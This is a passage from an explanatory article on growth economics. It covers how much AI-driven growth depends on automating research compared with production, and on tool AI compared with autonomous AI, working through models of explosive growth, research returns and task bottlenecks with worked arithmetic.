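# How much of AI's economic growth depends on automating research and on general autonomous AI

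## The growth concepts behind the question

Economic growth is the increase in an economy's output of goods and services. Output per person in the United States has grown by around 2 percent a year for the past 150 years, according to *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021). Some researchers expect artificial intelligence to break that pattern. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give about even odds that AI will automate work widely before the end of this century and that growth of 30 percent a year or more will follow, though they caution against putting much confidence in that estimate. When Trammell and Korinek (2023) last revised *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, their survey of the theory, in September 2025, the statistics showed neither rising growth nor a sharply larger share of income going to machines.

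The growth dividend of AI is the extra output an economy gets from it, compared with the same economy without it. For anyone thinking about safety, the size of the dividend matters less than which AI capabilities it depends on. If most of it comes from tools that help people at work, and from spreading those tools through the economy, a society could give up the riskiest capabilities and lose little growth. But if most of it comes from AI that does research on its own, giving them up would mean losing much more, and the loss would increase every year as the missing growth compounds.

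### Output and what goes into it

A production function is an equation that links output to the inputs behind it. A common form is

$$Y = A \, K^{1/3} L^{2/3}$$

where $Y$ is output, $K$ is capital (machines, buildings, computers), $L$ is labour and $A$ is the level of technology. Take 8 units of capital, 27 workers and $A = 1$. Output is 2 × 9 = 18. Double the capital and the workers together and output doubles to 36, since the economy has simply built a second copy of itself. Double the capital alone and output rises only to 22.7, because the same 27 people now have twice as many machines to run. The next doubling of capital again adds 26 percent, and costs twice as much as the last one. A 10 percent improvement in technology, by contrast, raises output by 10 percent with no extra people or machines at all.

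Economists cannot observe $A$ directly, so they estimate it as total factor productivity (TFP), whose growth is the output growth that more capital and more labour do not explain. Suppose output grew by 3 percent, capital by 3 percent and labour by 1.5 percent. Capital accounts for one percentage point of output growth (a third of 3) and labour for another (two thirds of 1.5), so the remaining point is TFP growth. Jones notes that TFP also rises, even without new ideas, when people and capital move to places where they produce more.

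### Levels and rates

A level effect raises output once, while a growth effect raises its growth rate lastingly. Without AI, an economy with an output of 100 that grows at 2 percent a year would reach about 122 after ten years. If AI raised output by 10 percent once and growth continued at 2 percent, output would reach about 134. It would also reach about 134 if AI gave no initial boost but permanently raised growth to 3 percent, so a decade of data would not be enough to distinguish the two effects. After fifty years, output would be 296 with the level effect and 438 with the growth effect.

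Growth can also accelerate, meaning that the rate itself keeps rising. Writers often mix up two meanings of explosive growth. In formal models, it means growth that accelerates so fast that output becomes infinite in finite time. For example, output growing at 2 percent a year doubles in about 35 years. If each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit inside about 70 years. No real economy could complete them all, and Jones points out that if there is a best possible idea, technology would reach it and stop there. More loosely, explosive growth means very fast growth. Erdil and Besiroglu count any year in which world output exceeds 130 percent of its previous peak. Steady growth of 30 percent a year is on the borderline of their definition, but it doesn't meet the formal one because output stays finite at every date.

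### Where new technology comes from

Ideas differ from other inputs in that any number of people can use one at the same time. A million workers need a million computers, but somebody has to write the spreadsheet program only once. So income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, and the stock depends on how many people have been looking for them. An idea production function is the equation for how much new technology a given research effort yields. Jones writes it as

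$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

The left side is the growth rate of technology, and $R$ is the number of researchers. The exponent $\lambda$ allows for duplicated work. If it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress. The exponent $\beta$ is the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

Earlier models set $\beta$ at zero, so a fixed number of researchers could keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate forever, and doubling their number would raise growth permanently. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that this contradicts the record of the industrial countries, where research effort had grown enormously and growth rates had not. Later estimates support this. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more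 than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the 2017 working-paper version, they estimated that research effort in the whole US economy had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity, meaning TFP growth per researcher, had fallen 41-fold.

With $\lambda$ set at 1, those aggregate data suggest a $\beta$ of about 3. Say that 1,000 researchers raise technology by 1 percent a year today. Once technology has doubled, the same 1 percent takes 2³ = 8 times as many, or 8,000. If the number stays at 1,000, progress drops to an eighth of a percent. Steady growth therefore needs ever more researchers, 3 percent more for each 1 percent of progress, and since the share of people who work in research cannot rise past 100 percent, their number can in the end grow only as fast as the population. This is the semi-endogenous growth model. Growth in it comes from research that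 people choose to do, but its long-run pace comes from population growth:

$$g = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} \, n$$

The fraction $\lambda/\beta$ is the returns to research, $r$, which is the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research input rises by 1 percent. In this simplest version, output per person rises one for one with technology. With $r$ at one third and population growth $n$ at 1 percent, Jones gets long-run growth of 0.3 percent a year, far below the usual rate in rich countries. Tripling the number of researchers once has only a level effect in this model. It multiplies income by 3 to the power of one third, or 1.44, and growth then returns to its earlier rate. In a newer variant, *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), population growth still drives long-run growth, while saving and the share of resources going to research mainly set the level of income.

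Growth can take a long time to fall back to its long-run rate. If it jumps to 2 percent in an economy whose long-run rate is 1 percent, it takes 14 years to fall halfway back when $\beta$ is 3, and 203 years when $\beta$ is 0.2, the value Jones gives for computer chips. A level effect can therefore look like faster growth for a working lifetime.

Some economists reject the premise that ideas are getting scarcer. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) find that firms get more patents per unit of research input than they used to, but that firms' growth has declined after controlling for patenting. An article in the magazine Asterisk, *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. This evidence does not settle the matter, because patents are a poor measure of ideas (most firms never file one, and a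 patent from 1980 is not equivalent to one from 2020). The finding also has little effect on the equation, where $A$ stands for productivity, because the same research effort still raises $A by less than it used to. It matters more for AI, because if the obstacle is selling ideas, even a great many automated inventors would not remove it.

### Tasks, and how well one replaces another

The production function above treats capital and labour as single quantities, which makes it hard to define automation. A task-based model divides output into many tasks, each done by people or machines, and automation moves a task from people to machines. For example, 100 workers might be spread evenly over 100 tasks, all essential and in fixed proportions. If machines take over 50 tasks, the workers move to the other 50, two to a task, and output doubles if machines are plentiful. Automating 25 more tasks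 leaves four workers on each remaining task, so output doubles again. Research can also be divided into tasks. Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones (2025) models progress in a scientific field by the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

How tightly they do so depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task or input makes up for less of another. If machine time becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to human time, and firms respond by using 0.5 percent more machine time per hour of human time, the elasticity is 0.5. To see how much the elasticity matters, suppose output combines two equally important tasks, and one unit of each gives an output of 1. AI then raises the first task to 100 units, while the second stays at 1.

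| Elasticity of substitution | Output after the first task rises 100-fold |
|---|---|
| Infinite (either task will do) | 50.5 |
| 2 | 30.3 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, even an unlimited supply of the first task could not push output past 2. When the elasticity is below 1, the scarcest task limits total output. A weak link is an essential task that improves slowly and so holds back the rest. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) is based on this idea. For capital and labour as a whole, Trammell and Korinek take today's elasticity to be no higher than 1, which means production still needs both machines and people.

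### Why machines are not like people

Machines and workers are both inputs in a production function, but an economy that produces more can set aside part of the extra output to buy machines, while it cannot buy people. When food limited population, more output did lead to more people because more children survived. Trammell and Korinek cite a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer in which this explains the accelerating population growth of the distant past. More output no longer increases population in this way, and women in the high-income countries taken together now have too few children to keep the population from shrinking in the long run.

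In a modern economy, capital grows while the supply of labour stays fixed, so each doubling of machines raises output by only 26 percent. AI that replaces labour changes this by making labour what Erdil and Besiroglu call "accumulable", meaning that investment can add to it. Suppose a machine costs one unit of output, can do every job including building other machines, and yields half a unit a year. An economy with 100 of these machines produces 50 units, reinvests a fifth of that, and has 110 machines the next year. It then produces 55 units and adds 11 more machines. Leaving wear and tear aside, the economy grows by 10 percent a year without any new inventions, because production no longer depends on anything in fixed supply.

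A second loop runs through research. Output pays for computers, the computers do research, the research improves technology, and better technology raises output. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, call this the economic feedback loop. They also describe a technological loop, in which progress in one research field speeds up work in others. Growth explodes in their model only if the two loops together overcome the diminishing returns to ideas. A loop of this kind can also run inside the AI industry alone. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), effective compute (computing power adjusted for software efficiency) takes the place of capital in an ordinary growth model.

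### Two questions that people tend to merge

The loops depend on whether machines take over production or research, but this alone doesn't determine what sort of AI is needed. Tool AI helps a person who stays in charge of the work, while autonomous AI carries out whole jobs without a person directing each step. Either kind could be used in production or in research, which gives four combinations.

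| | Tool AI | Autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|
| Production | An assistant that suggests replies to a customer-service agent | Robots that run a factory and build more robots |
| Research | A program that predicts how proteins fold, for biologists to use | Virtual researchers that choose, run and interpret their own experiments |

The same product can fall in different cells depending on how it is used. A coding assistant belongs to production when a bank's programmers use it on the payments system, and to research when an AI company's engineers use it to train the next model. The second use is part of AI research automation, which means using AI to improve AI software or design AI chips. AI research is only a small part of all research, most of which concerns drugs, crops, materials and other subjects.

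The columns don't separate narrow AI, built for one kind of problem, from general AI, able to do most kinds of work. Tools are often narrow and autonomous systems are often general, but a driverless lorry is autonomous and narrow, while a chatbot that drafts letters and checks spreadsheets for its user is a fairly general tool.

Public debate tends to blur these distinctions. The newsletter Faster, Please!, in *Acceleration though AI-automated R&D*, asks readers to imagine AI as "a super research assistant" and within a few lines refers to "automated AI researchers", without noting the change from tool to autonomous worker. Other writers move from automating research to automating production. The slides for *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) open with a quotation saying that automating AI research is "enough", since the automated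 engineers would then clear every remaining obstacle to automating everything else. That may be right, but it is a forecast about how one cell of the grid leads to another, and it needs its own evidence. Anyone who assumes it will credit autonomous AI research with all the growth from AI, including whatever part the protein-folding program and the customer-service assistant would have produced without it.

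## Which kinds of automation make growth accelerate in theory

Whether automating AI research would be enough for a growth explosion depends on how that research connects to the rest of the economy, so a useful model has to separate AI research, other research and production. In a model of this kind by Davidson and colleagues, output becomes infinite in finite time once AI does about 13 percent of the work in every sector. If AI does only software research, it has to do nearly all of it before even software progress explodes. If AI does all production while people do all research, growth keeps accelerating as technology improves, but output stays finite at every date.

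### The condition for an explosion

The model has three kinds of research. Software research makes AI programs more efficient, chip research makes each chip more powerful, and general research covers everything else that raises productivity. A fourth sector produces the economy's output. People and AI share the work in all four, and $f$ stands for AI's share of the tasks in a sector. AI does its share with effective compute, $C$, which is the number of chips multiplied by their quality $H$ and by the efficiency $S$ of the software. In simplified form, output is

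$$Y = A \, K^{\alpha} \left( C^{f_Y} L^{1-f_Y} \right)^{1-\alpha}$$

Ordinary capital has an exponent $\alpha$ of 0.4, which leaves a labour share of 0.6. The baseline model sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 1, which is generous because a shortage of human work then slows output but never caps it.

Now give this economy 1 percent more effective compute and follow what comes back.

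- In production, output ends up $f_Y$ percent higher once ordinary capital has grown in step, and the extra output pays for $f_Y$ percent more chips.
- In software research, the research input rises by $f_S$ percent. With returns to research of $r_S$, software eventually becomes $f_S r_S$ percent more efficient, so the same chips do that much more work.
- In chip research, by the same reasoning, chips eventually improve by $f_H r_H$ percent.
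- In general research, technology improves by $f_A r_A$ percent. Output rises by more than that, because a richer economy also builds more ordinary capital, and dividing by $1-\alpha$ allows for this. The extra output again buys chips.

If the four amounts add up to 0.5 percent, the next round brings 0.25 percent, the one after that 0.125, and the extra compute levels off at 2 percent. If they add up to more than 1 percent, every round is larger than the last. Growth therefore explodes when

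$$f_Y + f_S r_S + f_H r_H + \frac{f_A r_A}{1-\alpha} > 1$$

The first and last terms make up the economic feedback loop because they operate through output and the chips bought with it. The two middle terms make up the technological loop.

Davidson and colleagues put the returns to research at about 1 for software, 5 for chips and 0.32 for general research. Dividing 0.32 by the labour share of 0.6 gives 0.53. The middle column of the table is calculated from these values, and the right-hand column shows the share of tasks that AI must do for an explosion.

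| Where AI does the work | Sum if AI does all of it | Share needed for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| All four sectors | 7.53 | 13% |
| Software and chip research | 6 | 17% |
| Chip research | 5 | 20% |
| Software research and production | 2 | 50% |
| Software research | about 1 | about 100% |
| Production | 1 | out of reach |
| General research | 0.53 | out of reach |

Chip research accounts for 5 of the 7.53 points in the first row, so the low thresholds depend mostly on one number. Trammell and Korinek explain that chip efficiency has doubled roughly every 18 months while the research workforce behind it has grown only a fifth as fast, which implies returns of about 5 if chip-makers have gained nothing from progress in other industries. But they have surely gained from some, such as optics and materials science. If only half of the progress came from chip research, its returns would be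 2.5 and the threshold for all four sectors would rise from 13 to 20 percent.

Automating 13 percent of production is also a bigger change than it may seem. At an elasticity of 1, the share of tasks that AI does equals AI's share of what firms spend on all tasks that people or AI could do. With a labour share of 0.6, automating 13 percent of production means that nearly 8 percent of national income goes to AI. For comparison, Trammell and Korinek put all US spending on information-processing equipment, most of which is not AI, at under 2 percent of GDP. But the condition is only that computers do some fraction of the tasks, so it can be met without a machine that can do every job or one that works unsupervised for months.

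Because $r$ measures how far technology eventually improves and not how quickly, the condition gives no dates. Davidson and colleagues estimate dates by simulating the economy, using recent trends in AI progress. With 15 percent automation the singularity comes after about 16 years, and with 20 percent after about 9. (Their text and the note to their graph give these two dates in opposite orders, but this order must be right because more automation cannot delay an explosion.) Full automation of software research with only 5 percent automation elsewhere brings the singularity within six years. The 5 percent adds 0.33 to the sum, 0.25 of it from chip research, so the returns to software research need to exceed only about 0.67, rather than 1, for growth to explode.

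Davidson and colleagues call this simulation simple and say its result holds up under bottlenecks only if task automation advances fast enough. The simulation also rests on limited measurements. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists two of the missing estimates as future work: the condition for self-sustaining acceleration when the economic loop is included, and the returns to research outside periods of steady growth. The second gap matters because the figure of 0.32 comes from decades in which research effort grew by a few percent a year, while the simulations apply it to an economy where research effort multiplies within a few years.

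### One sector at a time

More efficient software raises output only if AI does some of the production or some of the general research, because software efficiency enters the output equation only through effective compute. If AI does neither, AI companies could fully automate their own research and make their programs a million times more efficient without changing the growth rate of output. The same is true of chip research, so the 20 percent threshold in the table is for explosive growth in computing power, which spreads to output once AI does some work outside its own industry. At an elasticity of 1, even a 1 percent share of production is eventually enough to spread it, though no other result in the model depends more on the assumption about substitution.

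General research gives a sum of 0.53 even when AI does all of it, so each round of feedback is about half the size of the one before, and growth settles at a higher rate without exploding. How much higher depends on what the automated researchers run on. In Trammell and Korinek's version, they run on ordinary capital that grows in line with output. If returns to research are a third, automating all research raises long-run technology growth from a third of the population growth rate to half of it, or from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year if the population grows by 1 percent. In Davidson and colleagues' model, the automated researchers run on computers that human engineers keep improving, by 6 percent a year for chips and software together. A calculation from their equations shows output growth rising from about 1.5 to about 9 percent a year.

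The figure of 0.53 might also be too low for machines. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who argue that researchers' average ability has declined as research has drawn in a larger share of the population. Without that decline, they estimate that the returns to research would be three fifths, which would bring the sum for general research to exactly 1. AI would avoid the decline, since a laboratory can run any number of copies of its best model. A big AI system might also combine ideas that no one person could hold in mind at once. However, invention may need information that only real economic activity generates, such as how a product fails in use, and extra virtual researchers do not supply that.

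Even where automating research has only a modest long-run effect, it could have a large effect in the meantime. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, which by one estimate performs 10¹⁵ computations a second, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and the combined capacity of Nvidia's chips has been doubling about every ten months. The resulting burst of invention might fade if nothing else changed, but it might first produce machines that can take over production, which would make its effect permanent.

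Unlike the sums for the research sectors, production's sum of 1 doesn't rest on an estimate. If machines do all the work, twice as many machines produce twice as much, so a 1 percent increase in compute leads to exactly another 1 percent increase. With fixed technology, the economy grows at a constant rate, like the earlier one with 100 self-building machines. Better technology raises that rate because each machine builds more machines per year than its predecessor did. Suppose human researchers improve general technology by 0.3 percent a year, software by 1 percent and chips by 5 percent. These rates, which Davidson and colleagues use as their low calibration, result when the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year. A fully automated economy's growth rate would then double about every 18 years. If it began at 10 percent, it would pass 30 percent, which is explosive growth in the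 loose sense, after about 28 years. The growth rate would keep rising, but output would never become infinite.

Trammell and Korinek reach the same ranking in their survey. They conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions. They think automating research alone is more likely to have a moderate effect, but also more likely to make growth more explosive than automating production could. Automating only part of production might also be enough to speed up growth. If machines could build other machines but people still had to staff hospitals and restaurants, capital would grow fast. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor in consumer goods were 1, consumption would then grow at a fixed fraction of capital's rate. With a capital exponent of one third, for example, capital growth of 30 percent a year would mean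 consumption growth of 10 percent. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it requires an elasticity of exactly 1.

### Automating part of production

Full automation of production is a distant prospect, so it is worth asking what half of it would do. Write $g$ for growth rates. On a balanced growth path the number of chips and the stock of ordinary capital both grow as fast as output, so effective compute grows at $g_Y + g_S + g_H$. Putting this into the output equation gives

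$$g_Y = g_A + \alpha g_Y + (1-\alpha)\left[ f(g_Y + g_S + g_H) + (1-f)\,n \right]$$

Output growth appears on both sides because output pays for machines. Collecting those terms on the left and dividing by $(1-\alpha)(1-f)$ leaves

$$g_Y = \frac{g_A}{(1-\alpha)(1-f)} + n + \frac{f}{1-f}\,(g_S + g_H)$$

With the low calibration and no automation, growth is 0.3/0.6 + 1, or 1.5 percent a year. If AI does half the tasks in production, the first term doubles to 1, population growth still adds 1, and better software and chips add 6, so growth rises to 8 percent. The table extends this arithmetic.

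| Share of production tasks done by AI | Long-run output growth per year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 25% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 8% |
| 81% | 30% |

These are growth effects that depend on research, but AI does none of that research. Of the 6.5 percentage points that automating half the economy's tasks adds to growth, 6 come from human engineers improving chips and software every year, because each improvement now also raises productivity in those tasks. If chips and software stopped improving, growth would be 2 percent instead of 8. A society could therefore grow fast without using AI to develop AI, but only if people kept developing it.

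The same equations can be used to separate what research automation adds to growth from what production automation adds. If AI does 10 percent of the tasks, which is below every threshold in the model, growth settles at a steady rate in each case. The rates are again calculated from the returns that Davidson and colleagues use, assuming the population grows by 1 percent a year.

| Where AI does 10 percent of the tasks | Long-run output growth per year |
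|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1.5% |
| Production | 2.3% |
| All three kinds of research | 2.5% |
| Research and production | 5.6% |

Automating a tenth of production adds 0.7 points to growth and automating a tenth of research adds 1.0, but doing both adds 4.1. More than half of the combined gain comes from each kind of automation making the other more valuable. Better AI is worth more when more of the economy runs on it, and a larger economy buys more chips for research. Research therefore has no fixed share of the gain, because its contribution depends on which is automated first. Automating research adds 3.3 points if production is already automated, and automating production adds 3.1 if research already is.

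### Growth from more machines

A much simpler calculation by Erdil and Besiroglu shows how far automation could go with no new technology at all. They assume that an AI system can replace an average American worker at a fixed cost of $\bar{c}$ dollars, and that the economy invests a share $s$ of its output in more such systems and in ordinary capital. Output then grows by more than 30 percent a year if

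$$\bar{c} \le s^{10/7} \times \$150{,}000$$

Their estimate of $\bar{c}$ assumes that the brain performs 10¹⁵ computations a second. At the hardware prices they use, the computing power to match one worker then costs about $15,000. At that cost, the economy must save at least 20 percent of its output, a normal rate for Western countries and lower than Japan, China and Singapore have reached. A delay of a few years between investing and getting the extra workers lowers the growth rate only slightly.

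However, this result is sensitive to the estimate of the brain's computing speed. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) gives a range of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ computations a second. At the bottom of that range, a digital worker costs $150,000, and the economy would have to save everything it produced. Hardware would have to become about ten times cheaper for the original conclusion to hold. Better chips would eventually make it that cheap, but the growth would then depend on new technology.

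Erdil and Besiroglu also make an argument in which research matters. If every input can grow through investment, output explodes when the sum of the returns to research and the exponent on those inputs exceeds 1. With returns of 0.32, the exponent only has to exceed 0.68, so growth would explode even with quite strong diminishing returns in production. A third argument is that if AI took over a large share of tasks within a few years, the jump in the level of output could by itself look like explosive growth while it lasted. All three arguments assume AI that can stand in for human workers across most of the economy, so they apply far more to general AI than to tools.

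Restrepo, an economist at Yale, assumes fully general AI and still finds no explosion in growth. In his model, computers can do any work with a finite amount of compute, and the supply of compute grows at a rate $g_Q$. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as energy production and logistics, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as live entertainment and crafts, which need not. Computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, perhaps alongside people, while some supplementary work may stay with people indefinitely. From then on, output grows at the same rate as compute.

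Adding science to the model changes the growth rate by a simple factor. If ideas get harder to find at rate $\beta$, the three cases are

| What compute does | Long-run output growth | With $g_Q$ = 30% and $\beta$ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Production only | $g_Q$ | 30% |
| Science only | $g_Q/\beta$ | 10% |
| Both | $g_Q(1 + 1/\beta)$ | 40% |

The last column is calculated from a $\beta$ of 3, which matches the aggregate US data, and compute growth of 30 percent a year, which is close to the historical record. Restrepo puts world computing capacity at 10¹⁵ operations a second in 1980 and 10¹⁸ in 2007, a rise of about 29 percent a year. With these values, science contributes a quarter of the growth. If society gave future output the same weight as present output, science would also get a quarter of the compute in the long run, and a larger share at first because early discoveries benefit every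 later year.

Restrepo's results differ from those of Davidson and colleagues because of one assumption. He takes the growth of compute as given from outside the model, so neither extra output nor better science can speed it up, which removes both feedback loops. His results therefore can't count as evidence against an explosion. They show only how much automated science would add if something held the growth of compute steady, such as the pace at which people can build chip factories and power stations. Under that assumption, it adds modestly to an already enormous gain from production.

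### If more research does not mean faster growth

These research results all use the semi-endogenous equation, in which more research effort speeds up progress, at least for a time. Second-wave endogenous growth models, a rival family of theories, explain the record of the last century differently. In these models, a constant number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant rate, and adding researchers doesn't raise that rate because they spread out over more products. Suppose 1,000 researchers work on 100 products, ten to each, and every product improves by 2 percent a year. If the number of researchers doubles, firms launch another 100 products, and each product still has ten researchers and still improves by 2 percent a year. Consumers get a one-time gain in variety, but growth then continues at the same rate as before. If virtual researchers spread out in the same way,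 automating research would raise the level of output but not its long-run growth rate.

The data do not clearly favour either family of models. Bloom and colleagues found that individual technologies take more and more researchers to improve, which seems to support the semi-endogenous models. But this finding is also consistent with the other family if firms improve a product until further improvement becomes too hard, then replace it with a new one that is still easy to improve, so that progress across the economy never slows.

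In many of these models, the way inventors earn money keeps growth from accelerating. An inventor profits from a better process only until someone else improves on it. If inventions kept coming faster, each would be profitable for less time, and investors would withdraw before growth could explode. Trammell and Korinek describe a model by Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) in which partly automating research even lowers growth. In that model, inventing takes two stages and AI speeds up only one of them. The faster pace shortens the monopoly that rewards success in the other stage.

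This obstacle comes from incentives, and faster growth is still technically possible. A government that paid for research directly, or a company large enough to profit from its inventions without a patent, might get round it. Nearly all the models also imply that society could have had extremely fast growth long ago, without AI, by concentrating its researchers on fewer products. Any country could have tried that, and it is hard to believe that all of them overlooked it.

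One version escapes this problem by assuming that research on a given product cannot go much faster however many people join in. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and a crop takes a season to grow no matter how many scientists study it. Standard growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls that extrapolation implausible, but concludes that automated research will probably still produce a technological explosion. Trammell and Korinek note that the limit might be higher for AI researchers, which can share information far faster than people can and may therefore lose less from working in parallel.

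Automating production could still make growth accelerate even if research had a hard limit. If technology could grow no faster than 3 percent a year, a fully automated economy growing at 10 percent would grow at 10.3 percent the next year and at 20 percent after about 23 years. The second-wave theories give a serious reason to doubt that automated research would make growth explode, but no comparable reason to doubt that automated production would make it accelerate.

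### If returns diminish faster than the models assume

*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, argues against both routes. It responds to Erdil and Besiroglu and to an earlier report by Davidson. Its first argument is that investment alone can sustain growth forever only if the exponent on capital is at least 1, which economists call a knife-edge condition. Full automation puts the exponent at exactly 1, so the essay treats explosive growth as little more than a consequence of assuming that value.

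Growth would still be far faster than today's if the exponent on the inputs that machines can multiply were just below 1. Land and natural resources are the obvious inputs that machines cannot multiply, and Trammell and Korinek put their share of income below 5 percent. A 5 percent share leaves an exponent of 0.95 for everything else, and steady growth is then the rate of technological progress divided by 0.05. Progress of 1 percent a year would therefore produce growth of 20 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent in today's economy, where the exponent on capital is about a third. Research feedback would still make growth explosive if the returns to research exceeded 0.05, and the usual estimate is 0.3. A resource limit that technology could not relax would eventually stop growth, though probably only after a long acceleration.

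The second argument in the Foundation for American Innovation's essay is that the returns to research will fall from 0.32 towards zero unless there is a major breakthrough, just as an unlimited supply of guest workers drives down the value of each additional one. Part of this argument is double counting, because 0.32 already allows for ideas getting harder to find. The rest is a forecast that the difficulty will soon increase faster than it has so far. That must happen eventually if there is a best possible technology, but the essay does not estimate when, and the timing determines whether AI brings ten years of rapid growth or a hundred.

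A related worry is that increasing returns in one industry may not carry over to the whole economy. In the essay's example, a pizzeria invests its profits in making pizza more efficiently until its customers tire of pizza and want hamburgers, which the pizza research doesn't help make. This version of the second-wave argument has some force against a model with a single kind of technology. It has less against the model of Davidson and colleagues, which treats each kind of research separately and lets progress in one help another only where AI does the work.

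Lack of demand could also limit growth. According to the essay, people with limited time and finite senses will not want 30 percent more every year. In growth models, such people would lose interest in saving, since saving postpones consumption. Trammell and Korinek find that when machines keep getting better at building machines, the return on investment rises so fast that ordinary impatience cannot stop growth from accelerating. The acceleration stops only if people's willingness to postpone consumption falls quickly enough as they get richer. Satiation remains possible, because nobody knows how people a hundred times richer than today's would behave, but it would have to be stronger than the familiar tendency to value the tenth car less than the first.

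Perhaps the most interesting objection in the essay draws on the economist Thomas Philippon, who finds that productivity has grown by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages. He finds only one break in the US series over 130 years, around 1930, after the spread of electricity. Suppose productivity stands at 100 and gains one point a year. Growth is 1 percent now and will be half a percent when productivity reaches 200. If AI tripled the yearly gain, growth would jump to 3 percent and then decline in the same way. This may well be how an economy behaves when people do most of the work. In a fully automated economy, though, the productivity of machines sets the growth rate of output. Each yearly one-point gain in productivity then raises the growth rate by a constant amount, so growth accelerates even on Philippon's pattern, but more slowly than if productivity grew by a constant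 percentage.

The foundation expects AI to speed up growth, in a way that "could be quite dramatic", and doubts only that 30 percent a year could last. One of its reasons is political. The essay argues that a rich country's laws and property rights could not survive growth much faster than the 10 percent a year that China achieved from a low base. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that regulation could prevent explosive growth. But they doubt whether it would hold, because governments would generally have to keep coordinating even though each has a great deal to gain by defecting, and training a capable AI system keeps getting cheaper.

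## How tasks left to people limit the gains

Davidson and colleagues assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks in the baseline model they use to calculate thresholds for explosive growth. Most estimates are below 1, which means the scarcest tasks limit total output. The amount AI can add then depends on how much of the economy's work still needs people.

### What free AI would be worth

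The arithmetic is simplest when σ is 0.5. If the tasks produce amounts $Y_1$, $Y_2$ and so on, and the constants $\alpha$ measure how important each task is, total output $Y$ follows from

$$\frac{1}{Y} = \frac{\alpha_1}{Y_1} + \frac{\alpha_2}{Y_2} + \dots$$

Journey times add up in the same way. An instant train saves passengers only the time they used to spend on the train, and they still have to get to the station. In a competitive economy, each task's share of the sum equals its share of total costs. If tasks with a combined cost share of $s$ become free and unlimited, their terms drop out, the sum falls to $1-s$ of what it was, and output rises by a factor of $1/(1-s)$. For any σ below 1, the gain is

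$$\frac{Y_{\text{after}}}{Y_{\text{before}}} = (1-s)^{-\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

Jones and Tonetti derive this formula in a March 2026 draft that they label preliminary. The table shows the factor by which output rises.

| Cost share of the free tasks | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 30% | 1.09 | 1.17 | 1.43 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
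| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2 percent at σ = 0.5, and by less than 1 percent at 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti use. They also consider all cognitive work, defined as anything a remote worker could do at a computer. They assume that labour receives two thirds of GDP and that cognitive work accounts for half of that, or a third of GDP. Making all of this work free would raise output by 19 percent at σ = 0.3 (their draft prints 18). The published version of Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) also gives a gain of 19 percent, but from replacing half of all inputs, according to *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), on the Conversable Economist blog. The formula gives that result at σ = 0.2.

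The value of σ matters a great deal. Jones and Tonetti base theirs on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, including a literature survey with a mean of 0.3 and individual studies that range from 0.4 to 0.7. They treat these as upper limits, because firms that can automate more tasks have another way to replace labour. They also cite the share of income that goes to computers, which rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent of private business output during the dot-com boom and then fell to 3.0 percent, even though a chip now holds some 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace everything else, its share should have risen. The figures come from a 2024 release, so they include little of the recent spending on AI, but they cover decades in which the price of computing fell faster than almost any other.

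The free-task formula is seriously limited because it holds everything else in the economy fixed. It ignores the work that office workers replaced by AI could do next. If they all moved to the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, twice as many people would do those jobs, and the gain at σ = 0.3 would rise from 19 to 48 percent. If ordinary capital also grew in proportion to output, output would rise to 2.7 times its old level. That is a long-run figure, and it optimistically assumes that, for example, an accountant can rewire a house as well as an electrician can. Even so, the gain from automating cognitive work looks small mostly because the formula holds workers and capital in place. The formula also omits new products, faster research and benefits that GDP misses, such as longer healthy lives.

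### Seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti use the same framework to work out how much of past US growth depended on automation. In their task-based model, firms give each task to machines or people, whichever is cheaper. Machines improve faster than people, so they take over one task after another. When a firm switches, the two methods cost the same, so the switch adds nothing to productivity at first. The gain comes afterwards, because the task now improves at the speed of machines. This gives

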